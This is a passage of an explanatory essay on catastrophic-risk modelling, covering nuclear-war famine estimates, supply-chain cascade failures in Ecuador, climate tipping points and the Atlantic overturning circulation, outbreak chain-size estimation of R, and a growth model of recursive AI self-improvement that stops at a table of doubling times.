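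In 2022 the Rutgers group and a team of crop, livestock and fishery modellers published an influential estimate of how many people would starve. It covers six wars, each starting on 15 May and lasting a week. A climate model supplies weather data to a crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and supplies sea temperature and plankton growth to a fishery model. These four crops and fish provide almost half of the calories people eat. The modellers assume that all other crops decline by the average decline of these four, and that meat and milk decline in step with feed and pasture.

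Fish cannot make up for the lost grain, because the wild ocean catch supplies only about half a percent of calories and would fall by about 30 percent after a nuclear war that produced 150 Tg of soot. The National Academies cite a finding that heavier fishing in already overfished seas would eventually reduce the catch by 70 percent.

The rest of the estimate depends on what people do:

- The world eats all its stored food in the first year.
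- International food trade stops. A country that grows 40 percent of the grain it uses keeps 40 percent of its grain calories, minus the harvest losses.
- People eat half of the grain that farmers would have fed to animals, and the animals get the other half.
- Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for an underweight person to keep working, and gives the others nothing.

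The table shows how many of the 6.7 billion people living in the studied countries in 2010 would have no food at the end of the second year. The modellers count these people as dead.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Killed in the attacks | Without food | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
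| 37 | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

Up to 47 Tg of soot, each teragram leaves 51 to 58 million people without food, so the totals show no threshold. In the largest war, the figure falls to 36 million because fewer people are left to lose their food.

### Changing one assumption at a time

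The totals have no threshold largely because the modellers assume that trade stops. By the same method, ending food trade in 2010 with normal harvests and no war would have left 5.2 percent of people, about 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war (5 Tg), where people eat some of the animal feed. The toll for that war therefore mainly reflects how much countries depend on imports.

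If the world shared its food equally, everyone would have enough after the 5 Tg war, even if farmers kept all their animals and households wasted as much food as before. With 16 Tg, there would be enough if households halved their waste, and with 27 Tg, if they wasted nothing. With 47 Tg, people would also have to eat all the grain now fed to animals. Estimated deaths from the 47 Tg war can therefore range from almost none to 2.5 billion for the same weather and harvests, depending on how food is shared and used.

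Even full cooperation could not feed everyone in the largest war. With no waste and no grain for animals, the average supply would be about 1,080 kilocalories per person a day, less than a resting body uses, so sharing it equally would eventually starve everyone. Giving 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible would feed 57 percent of the population and leave about 2.9 billion people without food, compared with 5.3 billion when trade stops. A straight line between the 47 and 150 Tg results suggests that above about 84 Tg the world could no longer feed everyone, but this threshold appears only if countries cooperate.

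Other adjustments help less in the largest war. Eliminating household waste reduces the number of people without food from 5.3 to 5.1 billion. In the United States, feeding half of the animal feed to people reduces the loss of food after a 16 Tg war from 46 percent to almost nothing. After a 150 Tg war, the loss is about 99 percent either way because there is hardly any feed to divert.

The modellers simulated each war that produced more than 5 Tg of soot only once, with one climate model and one crop model. They left out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and damage from ultraviolet radiation, and assumed that irrigation water never runs short. These simplifications bias the estimate downward, but leaving out hardier crop varieties, new farmland and new kinds of food biases it upward.

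### Whether people would adapt

Critics object most strongly to how little adaptation the 2022 estimate assumes. *That one apocalyptic nuclear famine paper is bunk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the estimate "basically useless" because of its assumptions. That goes too far, since the modellers state their assumptions and anyone can vary them, but the headline figures do assume that people hardly adapt. People adapted even to the much smaller cooling after the Tambora eruption of 1815. When crops failed in New England the following summer, farmers sold livestock they could not feed, and people ate fish they had previously refused.

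Preliminary modelling by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, suggests that after a nuclear war that produces 150 Tg of soot, with no food trade, rationing stores, cutting waste and no longer using crops for animals and biofuel would roughly triple the supply of calories. New foods such as seaweed, sugar from wood fibre and protein from microbes that feed on methane or hydrogen could add to this, but the evidence for them is still limited. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of this research, recommends pilot field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

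A rival estimate from 2023 puts the expected famine deaths from a large nuclear war at 392 million, or 4.4 percent of a future population of 8.9 billion. It is based on an expected 2,100 or so detonations, a fifth of them aimed at cities, and 22 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. It treats famine as negligible below about 11 Tg, assuming that adaptation and continued trade would cover smaller losses. If cooling from the soot ended all food trade, the estimate would rise to 9.4 percent of the population, or about 830 million deaths. With no adaptation either, it would be about 25 percent, or 2.2 billion.

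The amount of soot affects the estimate even more than the assumptions about trade and adaptation, which change it by a factor of about six. The rival estimate gives equal weight to the Los Alamos and Rutgers findings on how much soot a burning city sends into the stratosphere. Using only the Los Alamos findings would reduce the expected deaths to about 47 million, while using only the Rutgers findings would raise them to about 3.2 billion, almost 70 times as many.

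The two sides also disagree about how little people can live on. Critics point to a village in Papua New Guinea where adults ate about 1,680 kilocalories a day, and to the Central African Republic, where the recorded supply in 2015 was 1,730 but few deaths were attributed to malnutrition. One reply is that such records omit smuggled food, and that people starved to death on rations of about 1,700 kilocalories in the Second World War. People's needs depend on their size, age and work, so 1,911 is better understood as a planning figure than as a survival threshold.

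More seriously, the lower estimates leave out famine caused by destroyed infrastructure. ALLFED's modelling and the 2022 estimate both assume that power grids, transport and telecommunications still work. A factory that turns wood into sugar needs electricity, spare parts and a way to deliver its product. New food production in rich countries would also do little for people in poor importing countries if trade had stopped.

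Adaptation and trade may succeed or fail together. Suppose each has a one in five chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both occur in one case in 25, but if the same broken ports and distrustful governments cause both, they could occur together in one case in five. Supporters of research into new foods argue that adaptation can also protect trade, since governments that know they can replace lost harvests have less reason to ban exports. Critics reply that bans and preparations can both be partial, so outcomes between full cooperation and collapse are likely too.

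The National Academies found that a shock could spread through trade, finance and communications to people far from the war, but they do not give a death toll. Economic models are a poor guide because most assume that markets stay close to balance, whereas a war would disrupt labour, transport and supplies at once. Researchers cannot yet identify the point at which combined failures would cause a society to break down. The Academies see "significant potential to survive nuclear winter" if countries stockpile food and medicine beforehand.

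The National Academies judge the effects on society, along with the fires, to be among the most uncertain parts of the chain, and say policymakers most need answers about those societal effects. A United Nations scientific panel is now updating the assessment of nuclear war's effects, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

### When several suppliers fail at once

Records of trade between companies allow a more exact study of joint failure. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) uses Ecuador's 2015 tax data to map 3.4 million links between 86,385 firms, then simulates what happens when firms stop producing. A firm's economic systemic risk index (ESRI) is the share of the country's total production lost when that firm fails, both directly and through the resulting cascade.

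In the model, a failed firm's customers lose supplies and its suppliers lose sales. If a customer needs several essential inputs, the scarcest one sets its output, so losing half of two such inputs costs no more than losing half of one. This makes some joint failures less damaging than the sum of their separate effects. Others are far more damaging, because customers can no longer find a replacement supplier. The model measures how hard supplier i is to replace with the factor

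σ_i = min[s_i / Σ s_j (1 − x_j), 1]

where s is a firm's normal sales, x is the share of its production it has lost, and the sum covers all firms in the same industry. A supplier with 5 percent of its industry's sales has a σ of 0.05 in normal times, so its failure barely affects its customers. If it fails after the rest of the industry has lost 95 percent of its output, σ reaches 1 and customers feel the full loss.

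To compare joint and separate failures, Fialkowski and colleagues divide the loss when a set of firms fails together by the sum of the losses when each fails alone:

α = ESRI(all together) / Σ ESRI(each alone)

In a smaller network built around Ecuador's seafood industry, output falls by 6.5 percent if the largest cargo handler fails and by 0.2 percent if a much smaller one fails. If both fail, it falls by 35 percent, which makes α about 5. But if the two cargo handlers with the largest market shares fail together, output falls by only 6.7 percent, slightly less than the sum of their separate losses. An inspector therefore could not identify the more dangerous pair from market share alone.

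The largest amplification in the national network was 257, for two firms that would cause a combined loss of 0.36 percent if they failed separately but would stop about 94 percent of production if they failed together. One is a small but essential supplier to a firm whose own failure would bring down most of the network, and the other is a large firm in the same industry that could normally replace it. Such cases are rare. Among two million randomly chosen pairs, only 0.14 percent had an α above 4. Amplification raised the average loss from a double failure by just 0.71 percent, so the average gives almost no indication of the danger.

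The network has more than 3.6 billion possible pairs of firms, and a random sample of them included none that severely disrupted the whole economy. The researchers therefore simulated the failure of larger groups, using 100,000 random groups of 500 firms and 100,000 of 100. They left out the 95 firms that could each cause a loss of more than 10 percent alone. In 235 groups, the joint loss was at least three times the sum of the separate losses. They then removed one firm at a time from each of these groups and identified the firms whose removal reduced the loss by at least 10 percent.

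This search found 86 pairs, 53 triples, 17 sets of four and four sets of five. Thirty-nine of these sets would each stop more than 90 percent of production. Any given pair had a 96.8 percent chance of appearing together in at least one group. The same calculation gives any given triple a chance of only about 2 percent. If the search detected every dangerous triple it sampled, the 53 it found would imply a few thousand in the whole network.

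An importer can replace one lost supplier of grain or fertiliser, but not if the alternative suppliers fail or ban exports at the same time. Simultaneous losses can therefore do more harm than the same losses would separately. Models of bank losses that have no replacement mechanism do not show this amplification, because they include no buffer that simultaneous failures could remove.

The size of the effect in Ecuador is less certain than its cause. The data omit inventories, international trade and details of what each firm makes, and the model does not let prices rise or firms find new suppliers. The cascades might take months, which would give firms time to adapt, so Fialkowski and colleagues treat the losses as an upper bound. In a global catastrophe, however, the model could underestimate losses because it assumes that roads, electricity, government and the workforce survive, and that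 imports do not fail along with domestic supplies. It also measures lost production in money, so it does not estimate how many people would go without food.

Amplification is also limited, because a country cannot lose more than all of its production. The average firm in the search has an index of 0.015 percent. If about 6,700 such firms, or 8 percent of the network, fail together, their separate losses already add up to the whole economy, so α cannot exceed 1. Hidden combinations of firms therefore matter most in a limited shock, such as the loss of a few fertiliser plants or ports. A war that directly destroyed a large part of the economy would leave much less for them to amplify.

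## Climate tipping points and their warning signs

After a nuclear war, most of the cooling would end within a decade or two as the soot fell out of the air. But warming from carbon dioxide could push some parts of the climate past a tipping point, so that they would not recover even if carbon dioxide levels fell again. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, names a positive feedback for each of the main candidates. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries the salt that helps keep it running, the surface of an ice sheet sinks into warmer air as it melts, and the Amazon forest supplies part of its own rain.

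Nobody has measured one of these systems while it tipped, so the modern record gives no direct estimate of where the thresholds are. But theory predicts that a system's fluctuations change as it approaches certain tipping points. If this is true of the climate, measurements could reveal a mechanism before it starts.

### A state that disappears

The simplest equation with two stable states is

dx/dt = x − x³ − p

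where x is the state of the system, such as the strength of a current on a scale centred on zero, and p is the push on it. The system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero. Without a push, this happens at x = 1, 0 and −1. The strong state at 1 and the weak state at −1 are stable, like valleys, and the state at 0 is the ridge between them.

As p increases, the strong state declines and the ridge moves up towards it. They meet at x = 0.577 when p reaches 0.385, and both disappear. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. With no resting place left nearby, x falls to the weak state, now at −1.155. Increasing p up to the fold lowers x by 0.42, and the slightest further increase lowers it by another 1.73.

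Reducing p to just below 0.385 makes the strong state possible again, but x stays in the weak state, which is still stable. The weak state disappears only when p falls to −0.385, and x then jumps back up. For any p between these two values, the system can be in either state, depending on its history. This difference between the outward and return paths is called hysteresis.

A system can also tip before it reaches a fold. A large random shock can knock it over the ridge. In rate-induced tipping, external conditions change so quickly that the system can lag behind the moving valley and end up on the wrong side of the ridge, even though the valley never disappears.

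### Why recovery slows

After a small shock, x returns to the strong state at a rate of 3x² − 1. The rate falls from 2 without a push to zero at the fold, because the valley becomes flatter as the ridge approaches. This decline is called critical slowing down. Researchers cannot shock the Atlantic and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. If each disturbance takes longer to fade, successive measurements become more alike and the disturbances accumulate into larger swings.

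A first-order autoregressive process shows how large these effects are:

x_(t+1) = φx_t + ε_t

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step, and ε is a new random shock with variance s². The correlation between successive measurements is φ, and the variance of x is s²/(1 − φ²). The table assumes one measurement a year and s² = 1. Its last column gives the typical error in an estimate of φ from 50 years of data, roughly √((1 − φ²)/50).

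| φ | Years for half a shock to fade | Variance of x | Error in φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.06 |

An increase in φ from 0.5 to 0.9 quadruples the variance and would be obvious in two 50-year records, but an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 is smaller than the error in either record. Unfortunately, most of the slowing comes late, because the recovery rate near a fold is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. A system that has covered three quarters of the distance to the fold still recovers half as fast as it did at the start.

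The variance also doubles if s² doubles, even if the system recovers as quickly as before. Stormier weather could cause this, and so could newer instruments that pick up swings older ones missed. It helps to check φ too, but φ also rises if the shocks start to last longer.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. The flow is about 17 million cubic metres a second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv). Meltwater and rain dilute the salt, and warming makes the surface water lighter, so the water sinks less readily and the flow can weaken. A weaker flow carries less salt north, which makes the water there even less dense and weakens the flow further.

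Instruments have monitored the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) therefore used sea surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute for direct measurements. They subtracted twice the change in the global average sea surface temperature to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and month-to-month correlation of the adjusted temperatures rose above their earlier range around 1970.

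They then fitted an equation that describes any fold at close range:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

X is the strength of the circulation, A and m are constants, and σdB is random noise. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ had risen at a constant rate since 1924 and that the strong state would disappear when λ reached zero. The article originally gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 2025 to 2095 for the collapse. Their 2025 *Author Correction* fixed a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. The corrected estimate is 2065, with an interval of 2037 to 2109.

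The warning signal is modest. In one of the two fits, the correlation between successive months rises from about 0.77 in 1924 to 0.87 in 2020, and the variance nearly doubles. The same fit implies that the warning would be usable only briefly. In 50-year windows of data, the rise in variance becomes detectable about 60 years before the fold. From about 20 years before the fold, the average wait for a random collapse is shorter than the 50 years of data needed to detect the rise.

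*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times* (Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2024) argued that predicted tipping dates are unreliable. It showed that the method can give a collapse date even for a system with no tipping point, if the forcing on the system grows unevenly and the noise changes over time. *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026) argued that the corrected version of the method is also unreliable.

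Their most important objection is that the equation has a fold whatever values A, m and λ₀ take, so fitting it can suggest when a collapse will come but not whether one will. Morr and colleagues added a cubic term, which allows either a fold or a smooth decline. The new equation fitted the temperature record at least as well and predicted continued gradual weakening with no collapse. They then used the new equation to generate artificial records that never tip. When they applied the original method to these records, it gave collapse dates clustered around the middle of this century, similar to the date for the real Atlantic.

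The confidence interval is also too narrow. In one test with artificial records that tipped in the year 3924, the published procedure's interval almost never contained the true date, partly because a term in the calculation penalizes small values of A. Without this term, and with other improvements to the code, the interval for the real record runs from 2042 to 5108.

The temperature record raises further doubts. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen justified subtracting twice the global warming partly by arguing that northern seas warm faster than average, but Morr and colleagues found that the Pacific at similar latitudes has warmed at almost exactly the average rate. In the Ditlevsens' own check, subtracting the global warming only once delayed the estimated collapse to 2123. When Morr and colleagues weighted the map cells correctly by area and left out those with sea ice, the record no longer passed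 the original test for increased variance and correlation. Early measurements were also sparse, and the method used to fill the gaps smoothed out some of the early swings, so part of the later rise in variance is artificial. Other temperature datasets give collapse dates spread over thousands of years.

These objections invalidate the predicted dates, but they are not evidence that the circulation is safe. Morr and colleagues accept that it may already have lost stability and could collapse. The study they criticise also includes the caveats that its equation might be wrong and that a collapse might be only partial.

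### What climate models show

*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, by Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), examines how the circulation responds in 34 climate models when carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. After 90 years it had weakened by between 20 and 81 percent, with an average of 54 percent, and had mostly levelled off. In seven of the models, the team also added 0.3 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic, which weakened the circulation by 50 to 80 percent.

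The Atlantic circulation continued because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and an equal amount of water had to sink somewhere. If it no longer sank in the Atlantic, it would have to sink in the Pacific or Indian Ocean. A new overturning circulation appeared there in 91 percent of the models after carbon dioxide quadrupled, but it was too weak to replace the Atlantic circulation completely. Baker and colleagues concluded that an Atlantic collapse this century is unlikely, but warned that the models would understate the risk if they underestimate how strong the new circulation could become.

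Some of the confusion about this result arises because Baker and colleagues use "collapse" in two senses. In describing the experiments, they mean a circulation that stops or reverses. In their conclusion about this century, they mean a flow below 6 Sv, a definition they added in an *Author Correction* (2025). A 17 Sv circulation that lost 81 percent of its strength would carry about 3 Sv, below that threshold. In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?*, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf (2025) complained of confusing messages in the paper's title and press releases.

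Models may also overstate the AMOC's stability. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports critical slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and models. The modelled signal matches the observed one only after warming exceeds the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that the real circulation loses stability sooner than the modelled one. This argument does not require estimating a tipping date, but it still depends on the observed signal being real. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the AMOC does not collapse abruptly this century in any of the models in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but that the panel no longer has high confidence in this finding.

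Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether the speed of warming matters. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) simulated carbon dioxide rising to four times its pre-industrial level at three speeds. At 0.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) was still running after 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 ppm a year, it began to collapse at about 2°C. Carbon dioxide actually rose by about 2.6 ppm a year over the past decade. Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust, so surface and deep water become lighter together, whereas fast warming makes the surface water lighter first and it stops sinking.

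In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different model in which the Greenland ice sheet melts and responds to the climate. The circulation lost about 1.6 Sv for each degree of warming, falling to 6 Sv at 7°C and 3 Sv at 10°C. When the researchers reversed the warming, the circulation recovered along almost the same path. Doubling or tripling the rate of emissions hardly changed how much it weakened at a given temperature. The circulation therefore collapsed by the 6 Sv definition without crossing a tipping point. The ice sheet did not recover in the same way and kept losing mass after the warming stopped.

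The results probably differ more because of where the models start than because of how fast they warm, since Guo's team also tested rapid warming. Van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic in advance to correct a bias in their model, which put it close to its fold at about 0.5 Sv. With only 0.18 Sv added, the circulation recovered in a moderate emissions scenario where it had collapsed with 0.45 Sv. Their result shows that rapid warming can tip a circulation already near its limit. Researchers still dispute whether the real Atlantic is that close.

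In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss the Atlantic Ocean circulation. Their report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), says they broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken and that 20 years of direct measurements are not enough to isolate the effect of human emissions. They disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic emissions could tip it. The report also says that the evidence for total collapses in the distant past is weaker than researchers once thought, and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose".

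### False alarms and missed warnings

Critical slowing down occurs in systems that stay close to their resting state while the push on them changes slowly, but greenhouse gas concentrations are changing quickly compared with the deep ocean. Lohmann simulated a fold under a fast, steady push and found that the variance rose steeply only long after the system had passed the fold. Even this late rise was clear only when he compared thousands of simulated runs. The real climate provides a single record, so an analyst has to subtract the underlying trend first, which removes much of the signal.

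Rate-induced tipping also causes false alarms. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) reports that in simulations of the Atlantic circulation, the standard indicators tended to flag runs that later recovered. A random shock that tips the system far from any fold bifurcation may give no warning.

Analysts can also measure the wrong variable, because the slowing affects only some combinations of temperature, salinity and flow. In several models, the strength of the circulation does not fluctuate more before a collapse. Searching many regions and variables for a rising signal does not solve this, because in simulated collapses about as many show a significant fall as a significant rise. Even when a signal is genuine, analysts cannot tell from it what will happen next. Models of the Greenland ice sheet have stable states in which only the north or only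 the south has melted, and critical slowing down could precede a partial loss as well as a complete one.

Lohmann calls the result a catch-22. The method was appealing because it needed no realistic model of the system, but researchers need such a model to establish that a signal comes from critical slowing down and that it precedes a large change.

Ancient climate shifts offer some support for the method. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes a study by Dakos and colleagues of eight such shifts. In one, sediments recorded a slowing before the Earth cooled out of its last long greenhouse period 34 million years ago. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports that the climate flickered for more than a thousand years before northern Africa dried out, with extreme episodes of 20 to 80 years recurring regularly. But researchers chose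 these periods because they knew that a shift followed. To estimate how often the method gives false alarms, they would also have to apply it to long periods without a shift. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) points out that no collapse of the Atlantic circulation has been observed, so no method can be tested against one.

Ecology has far more cases, but *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which threshold responses to small changes were rarely detectable. The thresholds may be rare, or the data may be too noisy to show them.

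Some researchers now look for warning signs tied to the mechanism of collapse. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, simulated the first tipping of the circulation in a full climate model. They found that the statistical signals depended on which years before the collapse they analysed, and proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the collapse. In a finer ocean model, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show a slower northward drift since 1993. An abrupt jump would be much easier to recognise than a small rise in variance. However,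 the fresh water minimum and the Gulf Stream jump both come from models driven by added fresh water, and warming may weaken the circulation in a different way.

### The break-up of low clouds

A warning sign taken from climate models is useful only if the models include the mechanism behind the tipping point. Low sheets of stratocumulus cloud cover about a fifth of the low-latitude oceans and cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The air movements that sustain them can be as small as tens of metres across. A cell in a typical global climate model is tens of kilometres wide or more, so the models have to represent these movements with approximate formulas.

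*Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (Schneider, Kaul and Pressel, 2019) simulates a small patch of stratocumulus cloud in enough detail to resolve the larger air movements. The cloud tops cool by radiating heat upwards. The cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, and this stirring carries moisture up from the sea to replenish the cloud. Extra carbon dioxide and water vapour above the cloud send more heat back down, so the tops cool less and the stirring weakens. A warmer sea also evaporates more water, which adds energy to the cloud and makes it draw in more dry air from above.

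At about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, the simulated sheet broke up into scattered clouds. More sunlight then reached the sea and warmed it further. The team estimated that this would add about 8°C of global warming to that caused by the carbon dioxide itself. The sheet re-formed only after the concentration fell far below 1,200 ppm, as in a system with a fold.

The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from one patch of cloud to the whole planet. The simulation covered an area a few kilometres across and represented the rest of the tropics with a few simple equations, so large-scale winds could not respond freely to the loss of cloud. Sinking air helps hold the cloud layer in place, and if this sinking weakens as the climate warms, it would take more carbon dioxide to break up the cloud. Salazar and Tziperman (2023) also found two stable states in a simpler model, but the threshold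 for break-up depended strongly on how they represented rain and the mixing of dry air into the cloud. The mechanism is therefore more credible than either the 1,200 ppm threshold or the 8°C of warming.

The atmospheric CO2 concentration is now about 430 ppm. At the present rate of increase, it would take about three centuries to reach 1,200 ppm, and much less time if emissions grew rapidly. No one could find the 1,200 ppm threshold by extrapolating from small changes in a model that cannot simulate the clouds properly.

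### The dispute over studying the worst cases

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues cite the cloud simulation as one reason to study catastrophic warming. They argue that research has focused on warming of up to 2°C and neglected 3°C or more, even though moderate emissions could cause that much warming if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. They also argue that most studies examine one kind of damage at a time, whereas a catastrophe would probably combine famine, conflict, disease and extreme weather. They propose a research programme on how warming could cause mass deaths or the breakdown of societies because, as in ordinary risk management, a severe outcome deserves study even if it is unlikely.

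Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that extreme cases already receive too much attention, because much research relies on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Readers can easily mistake the results for a forecast of where current policies lead. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

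The complaints that climate studies exaggerate the likely warming and that they miss the mechanisms that make warming catastrophic can both be correct. Thousands of studies can assume very high emissions and still calculate only gradual damage to crops or coastlines, without examining whether clouds break up or food trade stops. Researchers can study those mechanisms further without treating the highest emissions as likely.

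The predicted dates for an Atlantic collapse show that the concern about misleading people is still justified. The interval that began in 2025 did not follow correctly from its own method, and the corrected one depends on an equation that assumes a collapse. Morr and colleagues say scientists should not give such dates to the public or policymakers, who could mistake them for reliable knowledge. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argued that the stakes are too high to ignore the signals. A government could act on those signals without a date, by cutting emissions sooner and funding continued ocean measurements.

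## Self-sustaining growth in outbreaks and in AI research

Epidemiologists can watch the same disease start to spread many times, whereas climate scientists have only one Atlantic to observe. The reproduction number R is the average number of new cases that one case causes. If R is below 1, an infection brought in by an animal or a traveller starts a chain of cases that dies out. The average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases, or ten at R = 0.9, and the same formula applies to cascading failures in a power grid.

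Above 1, a chain can keep growing until it runs short of people to infect. Suppose that a share z of a fully mixed population eventually catches the disease. Each person then has on average Rz contacts that could infect them, and escapes all of these with probability e^(−Rz), so

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

In a simple epidemic model, an epidemic infects 18 percent of the population if each case initially infects 1.1 others on average (R = 1.1), and 58 percent if R = 1.5. In a country of 50 million people, chains of infection end after about ten cases at R = 0.9, but an epidemic at R = 1.1 could infect 9 million.

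### How small clusters reveal the distance to the threshold

The formula for average chain size can also be used to estimate R. If the average chain has m cases, then R = 1 − 1/m, the share of cases infected by another person in the chain. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) applied this to monkeypox (now called mpox) in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984. The 209 recorded cases formed 147 chains. The first case in each chain came from an animal and the other 62 from people, so R was 62/209, or 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Full contact tracing, which is much harder to carry out, gave the same estimate.

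Reported monkeypox cases later rose about twentyfold. The virus may have begun to spread more easily between people, or it may have been jumping from animals more often. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by the sizes of transmission chains, but not by the case total alone, because extra infections from animals add chains without making them longer.

Most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith describe this unevenness with a dispersion parameter k, which is smaller when the spread is more uneven. The probability that a patient infects nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k), which is 80 percent for monkeypox using their estimate of k = 0.36.

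When some patients are more infectious than others, long chains are more common at the same R. Among 100 monkeypox chains, the largest has a 95 percent chance of being smaller than 17 cases. An official who assumed that all patients were equally infectious would set that limit at 10 and raise too many alarms. Underestimating the variation also makes statistical tests more likely to show a change in R when there was none. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations, this happened 10 to 16 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

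A few large chains can also greatly raise the estimate. *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* covers 135 cases in 43 chains in Tianjin, China, and estimates R at 0.67. Five of the chains contained 78 of the cases, and without them the same formula would give 0.33.

Errors in the records also bias the estimate of R. The estimate is too low if doctors miss cases at random, because chains look shorter, and too high if investigators thoroughly trace every outbreak they hear about but never hear of isolated cases. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found the method fairly reliable when surveillance catches at least 80 percent of cases. Merging separate chains also makes the estimate too high. The monkeypox cases occurred in 125 clusters, some of which contained several infections from animals, and counting each cluster as one chain would raise the estimate from 0.30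 to 0.40.

All of these estimates are averages over a period. An average of 0.67 could mean that R stayed at 0.67, or that it fell from above 1 to well below 1 after people began to stay at home. Clusters that are still growing on the day of the analysis cause another error, which *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* corrects for. R can also rise after the measurements end, for example if vaccination declines or the virus adapts to people.

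The formula's most serious limitation is that it can never give a value above 1, because any set of finite chains has a finite average size. *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico* points out that some chains die out by chance even when R is above 1. If a virus that spread as unevenly as monkeypox had an R of 1.5, about 81 percent of its introductions would still die out, after an average of three cases, and the formula would give those chains an R of 0.68. Five introductions in a row would die out about a third of the time. A short record of small clusters therefore can't rule out that a disease has already crossed the threshold.

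### A growth model of AI research

AI systems that improve AI could create a similar feedback loop. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of computing can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. At that rate, A doubles roughly every nine months.

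They start from a standard model of innovation in which the growth rate of A depends on research effort L and on how far the software has already advanced:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth from the same effort by about 30 percent.

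Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling A then lets the same machines do twice as much research, so L is proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1, continues at a constant rate when r is 1, and slows when r is below 1. The ratio r is also the number of times software eventually doubles each time research effort doubles.

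Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so it multiplies the next doubling time by q = 2^(−(λ−β)). If the first doubling takes a time T, all of them together take

T + Tq + Tq² + … = T/(1 − q)

whenever q is below 1. In an outbreak, a finite sum of this kind means that the chain dies out. Here the terms are times rather than cases, and a finite sum means infinitely many doublings before a fixed date. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

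| λ | β | r | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years | No finite date |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years | No finite date |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11 weeks | 5.2 years | 6.3 years |
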